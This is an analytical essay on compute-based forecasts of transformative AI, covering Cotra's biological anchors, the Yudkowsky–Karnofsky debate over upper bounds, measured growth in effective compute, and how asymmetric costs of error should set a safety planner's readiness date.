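Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) starts from a central estimate near Cotra's. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 FLOP to train with the methods of the early 2020s. AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take about 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP. In his model, this weaker AI already speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which brings the higher threshold closer. Alexander credits this feedback with moving the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. A planner using Davidson's work should therefore watch 10^32 as well as 10^36.

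Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines a similar account of automation with a model of the whole economy. In GATE, AI takes over a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises, and investors decide how much to spend on AI based on the returns they expect. The compute needed for full automation is an input that users can change, so GATE is a poor source for an estimate of that requirement, but users can explore what would follow from a given one.

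The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, works largely from the length of task that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures this "time horizon" by how long the same task takes a skilled person. Alexander reports the group's guess that AI will begin seriously improving itself when its horizon reaches between a few weeks and a few months, although the equivalent figure on METR's chart might be quite different. Such a threshold is useful because people can watch AI approach it year by year, but its location is still a guess.

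Alexander also considers Cotra's short-horizon anchor ruled out by METR's results, because by early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was close to completing some that take a day. That doesn't quite follow, since METR measures how long a task the finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience each training trial takes. Developers may have trained models mostly on short trials and found that the skills carried over to longer work, which is one of the ways Cotra thought the short-horizon anchor could be right.

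### The anchors against today's training runs

The Grok 4 training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the lifetime anchor's median and far below the medians of the other anchors. But the anchors assume the methods of 2020, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If methods improved threefold a year, the measured rate in Alexander's retrospective, then one FLOP in 2025 achieved as much as about 240 FLOP in 2020, and the Grok 4 run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

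The last column of this table shows when the largest run would reach each anchor's median if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from that point. The calculation simply assumes a constant growth rate and isn't anyone's forecast.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Multiple of Grok 4 after adjustment | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 0.08 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 80 | 2027 |
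| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 25,000 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 250,000 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 800 million | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 800 billion | 2037 |

The rate of 10.7 assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. With Epoch AI's more recent figure of fivefold growth in training compute, the medium-horizon date moves from late 2030 to early 2030. The lower rows are less reliable because reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would take nearly three million times Grok 4's physical compute, and developers could run out of money or electricity long before that.

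The adjustment for algorithmic progress affects even the top rows. At the slow rate Cotra assumed, Grok 4 would count as only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, still short of the lifetime anchor. At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, it would count as 5 × 10^31 FLOP and would already have passed the short-horizon anchor. Any claim that AI has or hasn't reached one of Cotra's anchors therefore depends on an assumption about algorithmic progress.

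Passing a median is weak evidence, and Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight. For the short-horizon anchor, she expected useful results well before anything transformative. She thought models trained on short trials could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of people's economically valuable work.

### Questions to ask of a compute figure

Comparing compute estimates requires knowing what each number counts and which year's methods it assumes. Kurzweil's 10^16 is a speed and Cotra's 3 × 10^34 is a total, so they can't be compared directly. A total also can't safely be compared with today's training runs unless it comes with the year whose methods it assumes.

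An author may argue that a given amount of compute would be enough, or that less would not be. Arguments from evolution or from indistinguishable text support only the first claim, so they give no reason to feel safe below that amount. A planner who fears early arrival needs evidence that smaller amounts will fail, and Cotra's main evidence of that sort was that companies had already tried small amounts of compute without success.

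A best guess and a bound differ in how much probability the author leaves on the far side of the figure. Carlsmith gave that probability as a percentage. Where an author doesn't, readers may be able to calculate it from the weights, as with the evolution anchor.

"Conservative" can describe one input, a whole set of inputs or the final answer. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters and labelled the ends of the range "most aggressive" and "most conservative". They explain that these ends amount to a 90 per cent confidence interval for the median estimate. That interval describes uncertainty about the median, so the true value could fall outside it much more than one time in ten.

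Finally, it matters how firm the author meant the estimate to be and whether later accounts have changed it. When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphics in isolation. One commenter thought all discussion of AI timelines should begin with her framework, but also argued for moving her compute distribution substantially lower. Even careful summaries differ from the original. Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15 per cent and the long-horizon anchor 20 per cent, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's report, and its medians for the two anchors differ from hers by a factor of ten.

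## Testing whether an upper bound holds

A forecaster who calls a compute figure an upper bound needs a good reason to think that much compute would be enough for transformative AI. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued over whether Cotra had such a reason, and six years of data on computing and algorithms are now relevant to that question.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued his case through a series of mostly imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. He wrote both sides, including the lines of OpenPhil, a character who represents Open Philanthropy and defends Cotra's report.

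In 1988, Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. He thought a human brain performs roughly that many, so he expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the supply of computing power, but they have no comparable chart of knowledge and almost no information about how much computing power a given level of knowledge would save. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out the date without knowing today's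 minimum.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing the number of operations seems more respectable only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy. The analogy is somewhat unfair to Cotra, who also counted the computation needed for training, and researchers can measure how that relates to model size in existing models.

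Yudkowsky's best argument is that an estimate based on a known method will probably be too high, because knowledge mostly accumulates and people find ways to build a mind with less computation. In about 2006, someone added up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history and got roughly 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky had forgotten the exact figure). He thinks it would have been a mistake even then to put that number in the middle of a wide distribution on the grounds that it could be wrong in either direction. Re-running evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so it was bound to take a huge amount of computation, and researchers had every incentive to find a method that took less. Yudkowsky could foresee that they would find one, though not that it would be gradient descent, the procedure by which today's models adjust their parameters.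 He puts the reduction in computation at ten orders of magnitude.

The OpenPhil character replies that Cotra had already allowed for this by assuming that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky applies that rate to two past systems and finds the results unbelievable. At that rate, a program built with the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and techniques from before 2017 could have matched the language model GPT-2 with about twice the compute.

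The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is Moravec's 1988 estimate. The OpenPhil character observes that it now looks far too low, because it covers the computing power needed to run a brain-like system but not to train one. Yudkowsky gives this some weight, but answers that hardly anyone in 1988 thought of training as a separate and enormous requirement. That explains Moravec's omission, but it doesn't show that such estimates err on the high side. The true requirement may fall every year and still be well above an estimate that left out training, which takes most of the computing power.

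### Can an estimate be too high and still not be a bound?

Later in the conversation, the OpenPhil character asks whether Cotra's calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky says this assumes that the design she describes would work at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspects that a human-sized version of GPT-3, trained with the methods available at the time, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

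The character objects that Yudkowsky can't call Cotra's estimate both too high and a poor upper bound. If her method would work with roughly the compute she estimates, her figure is a soft upper bound. It is then probably too high, because somebody will find a method that needs less compute before enough is available for hers. If ignorance about how to build AI could raise the requirement by more than an order of magnitude, her figure is a poor upper bound, but nobody can call it predictably too high. Yudkowsky replies that her proposal already requires ten trillion times as much compute as the earlier single-brain estimates. The character still asks whether he has to choose between the two criticisms.

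Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that". He revises his position to two separate claims, that Cotra's estimate is very little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and that his own model of AI progress happens to give earlier dates.

A planner should act differently in the two cases. If the method would work, she can treat the figure as a ceiling and put her central estimate somewhere below it. If it might not, she can't promise anyone that the figure will be enough, and she has no grounds for lowering it. Most people will be somewhere in between, which a simple formula can express. For a claimed bound of B FLOP,

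P(B is enough) = q + (1 − q) × s

where q is the probability that the described method works with B, and s is the probability that some other method does if this one fails. With invented values of q = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the chance that B is enough is 79 per cent, and B is a reasonable soft upper bound. With q = 0.3 and the same s, the chance is 51 per cent, so the supposed bound is really a median.

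The formula also suggests that Yudkowsky conceded too much. He expects developers to reach AI by some route that needs less computing power and that nobody has described yet, so his s is high. If q is 0.3 and s is 0.9, the probability that B is enough is 93 per cent. He could therefore have said both that Cotra's method would probably fail and that her figure was too high. The character's dilemma holds only if the failure of her method would make alternatives that need less computing power unlikely.

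### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disputes the low value of q. He doesn't think the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI, but he considers something close to it a strong contender. Yudkowsky called the original claim tentative and probably false, but with that small change Karnofsky regards it as "tentative and probably true". He also denies that Cotra assumed today's methods would be the ones to succeed. She estimated when one route would become affordable, and somebody might take a cheaper route first. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reports that she thought transformation might even be more likely to come from many interacting technologies than from a single giant training run.

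Later evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that progress has come largely from bigger training runs, as Cotra expected. Developers never ran Yudkowsky's exact experiment, because they kept adding techniques, but the general approach did not stall where he guessed it would.

Karnofsky argues more broadly that critics mistake the report's purpose. A climate model is meant to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, such as how hard it is to collect training data for some tasks. Karnofsky therefore uses it for "bounding" timelines rather than "pinpointing" them. In 2021 he gave his own probabilities for three dates and said he would struggle to understand the reasoning of someone whose probabilities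 fell outside a certain range.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs as large as almost anyone could imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100 they will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky found scenarios with enough compute by 2036 plausible, but each required several uncertain things to go right.

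Karnofsky's bounds are limits on what probabilities are reasonable, although he also describes them as bounds on timelines. His median is 2060, so he puts half of his probability after that year. He also leaves a one-in-three chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. Neither date is therefore the latest year by which he expected it to arrive.

The ranges are also out of date. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies a probability above 50 per cent by 2036, which is outside Karnofsky's range, and Alexander describes current opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This doesn't prove that Karnofsky was wrong in 2021, since he was judging the evidence available then, but it does mean that a range of reasonable opinion can quickly become outdated.

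### The missing environment

Karnofsky's confidence about 2100 depends partly on the evolution anchor, which may be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that Cotra counted only the computation inside animals' brains. A developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the complex environment in which those animals evolved. Sempere does not know how much computation the anchor omits, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that the bound "may be vastly understated".

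If each unit of brain computation needs r units of computation for the surroundings, then

total cost = brain computation × (1 + r)

Let r be the computation needed to simulate the environment divided by the computation needed to simulate the brains in it. An r of 1 doubles the total, a small change on a scale of orders of magnitude, but an r of one million raises the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Nobody has measured r. Simulating a game board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world with weather, chemistry and predators could easily take more than simulating the brains living in it. A much simpler world than Earth might be enough, but a developer who used one would be trying something evolution never did, and could no longer argue that the method has worked before.

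This would be a serious error in a bound, but moving the evolution anchor higher barely changes Cotra's overall median, because the anchor has only a tenth of the weight and nearly all of that weight already lies above the median.

### Four tests for a bound

An upper bound is credible only if there is evidence that the proposed method works. The evidence is strongest for evolution, which has produced human intelligence at least once. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone able to study the question would live on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life, even if it almost always failed to do so.

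An upper bound must also include all the computation required. Moravec's estimate left out training, and Cotra's evolution anchor leaves out the environment. Her generous assumptions elsewhere can't be relied on to make up for this omission. For example, she thought engineers could improve on natural selection, but neither the computation this would save nor the computation the environment would need has been measured.

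Turning a bound on compute into a bound on the date requires further assumptions about growth. According to Alexander, nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. Alexander saw this as one background assumption among many. He is right about a median, which hardly moves if there is a 10 per cent chance that hardware progress stops, but that chance is enough to invalidate a claim to be 95 per cent sure of a date.

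Finally, the forecaster should name an observation that would show that the bound is wrong. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT models would stop improving was useful because people could check it.

| Claimed bound | Evidence that the method works | Possible missing costs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor, on compute | It worked at least once | Simulating the environment | The environment costs far more to simulate than the brains |
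| Long-horizon anchor, on compute | Models have kept improving with scale, but nobody has trained one on trials lasting years | Data and environments for such long trials | Models stop improving before they can do the hardest tasks |
| Direct Approach, on compute | The scaling laws fit past training runs | Enough suitable text | The scaling law fails at larger scale, or a model writes convincing papers but can't do the research |
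| Year a giant training run becomes affordable, on the date | The same as for the long-horizon anchor | Time to hire researchers and build training environments | Spending, hardware or algorithms improve more slowly than forecast |

None of these upper bounds passes every test. The Direct Approach comes closest to being clearly falsifiable, because researchers can compare its scaling law with every new training run.

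### What Cotra got wrong

Alexander's retrospective, which draws on Crox's comparison of forecasts with Epoch AI's data, lets us check Cotra's inputs one at a time. This table converts her halving and doubling times to annual growth rates. The figures for spending and computation per dollar come from Epoch AI's more recent trends page, so the measured rows do not multiply exactly.

| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Measured growth per year |
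|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold from 2025, faster before | 3.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Length of training runs | Not in the model | Increased |
| Physical compute | 1.9-fold from 2025 | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold from 2025 | 10.7-fold |

Alexander's text gives the expected growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold. That is probably a slip, because 3.6 is also his measured figure for physical compute alone, and Cotra's assumptions from 2025 onward multiply to about 2.4. In the invented example from the opening section, using 2.4 instead of 3.6 moves the median crossing from nine years away to 13.

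Every error in the table made AI look further away. Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress and considers Cotra's estimates of spending and prices close. This is fair for the years before 2025, when she expected spending to climb quickly to $1 billion. But if the measured rates continue, her later assumptions about physical compute will also be badly wrong. They would account for about 44 per cent of the shortfall in growth on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms would account for the other 56 per cent.

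He judges that her conclusion was about twenty years too late, but he can only compare her date with the dates that forecasters now favour, because nobody has built transformative AI. The growth rates are measurements, but the amount of compute that transformative AI will require is as untested as it was in 2020.

Alexander also gives Yudkowsky a mixed score. He sees no change of paradigm since 2020, but credits Yudkowsky with a sound either-or argument: AI would come before 2050 because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would replace it. (There was always a third possibility, in which deep learning is slow and nobody finds anything better for decades.)

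Arguably, the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind did happen. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results from test-time compute, the computation a model performs while it works on an answer. Alexander treats this as a kink in the trend, partly because Cotra's model didn't measure it. But Yudkowsky had warned that the first successful design might use computation in ways her model didn't measure. However, the cost of test-time compute recurs with every task and can soon exceed the cost of hiring a person, so it may not save many orders of magnitude. Even so, a developer who can improve a model's performance with test-time compute may need less training compute than a bound on training alone would suggest.

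Alexander is also too easily reassured that Cotra's high and low anchors cancel out and leave the most plausible one in the middle. Averaging estimates of the same thing helps when their errors are independent, but the three neural-network anchors share one estimate of how efficiently a machine can match a brain, so an error in that estimate shifts all three in the same direction.

That estimate turned out to have a problem of its own. In Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), he passes on a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about how Cotra judged the efficiency of AI designs against the brain. She put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, give or take one, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have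 given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Alexander hadn't heard this before and asked whether everyone had missed it. (The penalty is larger than the tenfold one in her central calculation, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.)

This criticism supports Yudkowsky's case more than the error in growth rates does. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 3.5 billion in twenty years, so a comparison that gives the same answer at the start and end of that period can't reflect what researchers knew in 2020. Cotra used that answer as the starting point for her projection, and better data on growth can correct her rate of progress but not her starting point.

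### How fast do methods improve?

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. An earlier study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, and slower than most of that range. She reasoned that researchers could improve quickly on a narrow test they were targeting, but couldn't target transformative AI directly because nobody had built it.

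Her caution explains just under a third of the error, on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have assumed 1.7-fold progress a year, still far short of threefold. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard tasks, where many of those improvements remain to be made.

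| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Measured rate in Alexander's retrospective | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho's guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Ho's 80 per cent interval | 2-fold to 50-fold | 12 to 2.1 months |
| Range cited in *The Closing Window* | 3-fold to 60-fold | 7.6 to 2 months |

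Cotra's figure lies below even the slow end of Ho's interval, which is good evidence that it was too low, but there is much less agreement on what should replace it. In the invented example, if physical compute grows fivefold a year, the median crossing is anywhere from 2.1 to 5.0 years away under Ho's interval. A forecaster who wants an upper bound on the date has to use the slow end, which gives 5.0 years, but anyone worried about early arrival has to consider the 2.1-year estimate.

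### The record of forecasts

People have made compute-based forecasts for nearly forty years and have erred in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, gives a short history of the method. In the table below, the dates for Vinge and the young Yudkowsky come from Yudkowsky. The forecasters had somewhat different systems in mind.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date forecast | What happened next |
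|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Missed. In 1999 he moved it to 2040 |
| Vernor Vinge, novelist | 1993 | Probably 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, aged about 19 | 1999 | 2020 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Still open |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | By 2022 she had moved it to 2040 |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | 2043 | Crox's new inputs moved the model's date to 2030 |

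Moravec moved his date later by thirty years, and Cotra moved hers earlier by ten. Moravec had expected AI too soon because he left out the compute needed for training. Cotra included it but underrated the growth in effective compute, which made her dates too late if current forecasts are right. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that compute forecasts run late, or that they run early.

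Yudkowsky prefers a different explanation, a half-serious law he attributes to the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050, made in 2020, fits it exactly. Karnofsky thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates the fit, since Karnofsky's own median was forty years away and several people who used the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. The table fits the law better than Karnofsky suggests, because most of the intervals are between 20 and 30 years. But a forecast of 2030 made in 2025 doesn't fit the law at all, which is some evidence that forecasters are now responding to data rather than to what sounds reasonable.

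Karnofsky thinks Moravec did well. In 1988 most people would have dismissed human-level AI as not worth thinking about, and if it arrives around 2060 or sooner, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was closer than that dismissal. This is a low standard, and a planner who had prepared for 2010 might rate the forecast less highly. A forecast can improve on common opinion without being accurate enough to set a deadline.

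### Correcting the centre first

When a planner knows an estimate leans one way, she should correct it before adding any safety margin. Suppose she uses the invented forecast with growth of 3.6-fold a year, which puts the median crossing nine years away. She takes off four years to be careful and plans for five. If effective compute is actually growing tenfold a year, the median crossing is five years away. She believes she has a four-year margin, but there is an even chance the crossing will come before her deadline.

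To make such a correction, she needs to know the bias's direction and rough size. She knows both for algorithmic progress, because several measurements exceed Cotra's rate, but she knows only the direction for a future change of paradigm. Yudkowsky warns that some researchers may already know methods that need less computing power and that outsiders don't know about. She can best include this possibility as a probability. If there is a one-in-five chance that an undisclosed method cuts the requirement a thousandfold, the median crossing in the tenfold version of the example moves from 5.0 years to about 4.5, and the 10th percentile moves from fourteen months to about three. Unknown breakthroughs therefore affect the early end of her forecast much more than the centre.

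She also has to avoid counting breakthroughs twice. The measured rates already include the effects of past breakthroughs, such as the switch to transformers, so a separate allowance should cover only changes that are bigger or more frequent than those.

Some published estimates already include an adjustment for caution, which readers need to correct for. Karnofsky says he normally gives something a probability of 60 to 65 per cent when he would be mildly surprised if it didn't happen. He lowered this to 50 per cent for transformative AI by 2060 because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. Cotra did something similar when she decided to treat her result as a central estimate. She weighed opposing considerations in her head, and admitted that a more transparent analysis would handle them separately. A safety planner who fears being unprepared should start from Karnofsky's 60 to 65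 per cent, because his 50 per cent includes a margin against sounding alarmist.

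## Choosing the planning figure from the costs of error

A planner who has corrected her forecast for bias still has a probability distribution over dates and must choose one to plan around. The best choice depends on her loss function, which states how much she loses if the date she chooses is too early or too late by a given amount.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting 2009) uses a simulated contest to show how much the loss function matters. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset that averages about 1. A statistician knows the process behind the values and forecasts each day's expected value. An optimist says 5 every day, and a pessimist says 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician wins if the judges score by squared error. The pessimist narrowly beats her if they score by absolute error, and the optimist wins if they divide the absolute error by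 the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's information and knows the scoring rule in advance, wins or ties under every scoring rule.

In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2001, first published in 1969), the economist Clive Granger objected that classical prediction theory assumed the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. In business and economics, errors in one direction often cost more than errors in the other. He suggested adding a constant to the prediction to shift it away from the costlier error, and acknowledged that this was useful but not optimal.

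### Which number is the middle?

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2 or 12 years. The median is 2 years and the mean is 5. If the penalty for an error is its size in years, the three possible errors add up to 11 for a forecast of 2 and 14 for a forecast of 5, so the median is better. If the penalty is the square of the error, the totals are 101 and 74, so the mean is better. Squaring gives the ten-year miss so much weight that the best forecast moves towards the late date. For any distribution with a finite mean and spread, the median minimises the expected size of the error and the mean minimises its expected square.

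The choice has a huge effect on compute figures because they cover so many orders of magnitude. In the invented forecast, the standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude is what lifts the mean in raw FLOP so far above the median of 10^32:

log10(mean) = 32 + (ln 10 / 2) × 3² ≈ 42.4

The table below applies five loss functions to this one forecast, with effective compute starting at 10^27 FLOP and growing tenfold a year.

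| Cost of an error | Best figure (FLOP) | When effective compute reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Its square, in FLOP | 10^42.4 | In 15.4 years |
| Its size, in FLOP | 10^32 | In 5.0 years |
| Its size or its square, in years | 10^32 | In 5.0 years |
| Its size as a percentage of the true figure | 10^11.3 | 15.7 years ago |
| Its size as a percentage of the forecast | 10^52.7 | In 25.7 years |

Businesses often score forecasts by percentage error, as the fourth row does, even though the result looks absurd. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting collects, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used this measure. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage, so the scoring rewards very low forecasts. Here the best-scoring forecast is so low that a brain running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second would finish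 the computation in a fifth of a millisecond. It is also the mode, the most likely value when the curve is drawn in raw FLOP.

A forecaster can avoid most of this by measuring errors in years or orders of magnitude. Quantiles are safer still, because they don't depend on the unit. If half the probability lies below 10^32 FLOP and growth is known, half of it also lies before the date when effective compute reaches 10^32. The same is true of any other quantile. But when growth is uncertain, a late date can come from a high requirement or from slow growth, so the planner has to work out the distribution of dates first and take the quantile from that.

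Forecasters do not always make clear whether their central estimate is a median or a mode. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he, Kokotajlo and their co-writers tried to describe what they thought most likely in the AI 2027 scenario, but that for timelines one could debate whether that means the median or the mode. Kokotajlo's median is now 2030 and his mode is 2028. The group later objected to newspaper reports about how its forecasts had changed, but in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* it admits that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. A reader who compares an old mode with a new median will see a delay even if the forecaster has not changed his mind.

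Another problem with using the mean as a central date is that it is infinite if there is any chance that transformative AI never arrives. The median is finite as long as that chance is below one half.

### When every year of error costs the same

None of these central figures accounts for errors in one direction being worse than errors in the other. The simplest loss function that does so has two rates. Suppose each year that transformative AI exists without finished safeguards adds *a* to the loss, and each year that safeguards are finished but not yet needed adds *b*, because staff have to maintain them and some of the work goes out of date. Let *x* be the date when the safeguards will be ready, and *F*(*x*) the probability that transformative AI arrives before then.

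Now consider putting off readiness by one day. With probability F(x), AI will already have arrived, so the delay adds a day of being unprepared, at rate a. With probability 1 − F(x), AI will not have arrived, and the delay saves a day of waiting, at rate b. Delay is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected harm. The best date is where the two are equal:

a × F(x) = b × (1 − F(x))

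F(x) = b / (a + b)

The planner should therefore choose the date by which the probability of arrival is b/(a + b), which is a quantile. If the two costs are equal, this date is the median. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the same rule for economic forecasts, but they use a for the cost when the outcome is later or larger than the forecast, so a is the numerator in their formula. They point out that the rule works for a distribution of any shape, since the forecaster can read the value off the cumulative curve.

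In the invented example, arrival follows a bell curve with a median of 5 years and a standard deviation of 3 years. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, the best date is the 25th percentile. This lies 0.674 standard deviations before the median, or 5 − 0.674 × 3 ≈ 3.0 years from now.

| Cost of a year unprepared : cost of a year waiting | Quantile | Requirement (FLOP) | Best readiness date |
|---|---|---|---|
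| 1 : 9 | 90th percentile | 10^35.8 | 8.8 years |
| 1 : 1 | Median | 10^32 | 5.0 years |
| 3 : 1 | 25th percentile | 10^30.0 | 3.0 years |
| 9 : 1 | 10th percentile | 10^28.2 | 1.2 years |
| 20 : 1 | 4.8th percentile | 10^27 | Now |
| 99 : 1 | 1st percentile | 10^25.0 | 2.0 years ago |

At a ratio of 99 to 1, the best date to be ready was two years ago, so the planner should be ready as soon as possible. The same is true of any ratio above about 20 to 1, so once she knows the ratio is higher than that, a more precise figure would not change her plan.

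The table also shows what cost ratio a chosen date implies. The research director who plans for five years is acting as though a year without safeguards were no worse than a year of having them too soon. Her colleague who plans for fourteen months is acting as though it were nine times as bad. A safety planner who adopts the soft upper bound of 8.8 years as her deadline reverses that ratio. Her date is best only if a year of having safeguards too soon is nine times as bad as a year without them, which few safety funders would believe.

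The rule also applies to published forecasts. In the essay that Forethought published, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. If being late and being early are equally bad, a planner who trusts Kokotajlo would aim for 2030 and one who trusts Ord would aim for 2038. If being late is nine times as bad, they would aim for 2027 and about 2029. The comparison is rough because the two men define the milestone differently, but the gap between the planning dates shrinks from eight years to about two for someone who mainly fears being late.

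The best planning figure depends on how the costs grow with the size of the error, as well as on their ratio. Suppose the cost on each side grows with the square of the error and lateness is still nine times worse. The best figure is then what statisticians call an expectile, which in the invented example is 2.4 years instead of 1.2. It is later because squaring gives more weight to very long waits, and waiting is more likely than being late.

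Christoffersen and Diebold also examine costs that rise exponentially in one direction and roughly in a straight line in the other. A version for safety planning is

cost = 2^d − 0.69d − 1

where d is the number of years late, and is negative when the safeguards are early. Being five years late costs about 27.5 and being five years early about 2.5. On a bell curve, the best date is earlier than the median by 0.35 times the square of the standard deviation, which is 3.1 years in the example and gives a date of 1.9 years. If better evidence halved the standard deviation to 1.5 years, the best head start would fall to a quarter, or 0.8 years. Under the straight-line rule at 3 to 1, it would only halve, from 2.0 years to 1.0.

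This is why Granger's constant correction is not optimal when uncertainty changes. Christoffersen and Diebold find that a fixed correction can do worse than none when uncertainty is unusually low. That happens here, where a planner who kept her 3.1-year head start after the standard deviation halved would have nearly twice the expected loss of one who planned on the median.

### A catastrophe that costs the same however late one is

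Straight-line costs suit harms that build up over time, such as fraud or lost wages, but not a one-time catastrophe that would happen if AI arrived before the safeguards. That catastrophe would be just as bad whether the safeguards were a month or five years late.

Commuters face a mild version of this problem. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) models a worker who incurs a penalty for each minute early, another for each minute late, and a fixed penalty for being late at all. Without the fixed penalty, and if congestion doesn't vary with departure time, the worker's optimal probability of being on time depends only on the two per-minute penalties, as in the quantile rule. With the fixed penalty, it also depends on how unpredictable the journey is.

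Suppose each minute early costs 1, each minute late costs 3, and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 minutes. Without a penalty for being late at all, the commuter should allow 22.5 minutes and will be late a quarter of the time. If delays run up to 60 minutes, he should allow 45 and will still be late a quarter of the time. If any lateness also brings a penalty of 20, he should allow 27.5 minutes in the first case, which makes him late 8 per cent of the time, and 50 in the second, which makes him late 17 per cent of the time. With the penalty, the right quantile depends on the range of possible delays, even when the costs are the same.

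For the safety planner, let L be the loss if AI arrives before she is ready, and let h be the cost of bringing readiness forward by one year. Leaving out constants, her expected cost is

L × F(x) − h × x

Bringing the date forward slightly removes some of the risk, at a rate of L × f(x) per year, where f(x) is the probability density: the chance of arrival per year around date x. She should keep hurrying while that is more than h, and stop where

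f(x) = h / L

Suppose the loss is worth 20 years of hurrying, so h/L is 0.05. The density of the invented forecast is highest at the median, where it is 1/(3 × √(2π)), or 0.133 per year. At k standard deviations before the median, it has fallen to 0.133 × exp(−k²/2). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

k = √(2 × ln(0.133 / 0.05)) ≈ 1.40

x = 5 − 1.40 × 3 ≈ 0.8 years

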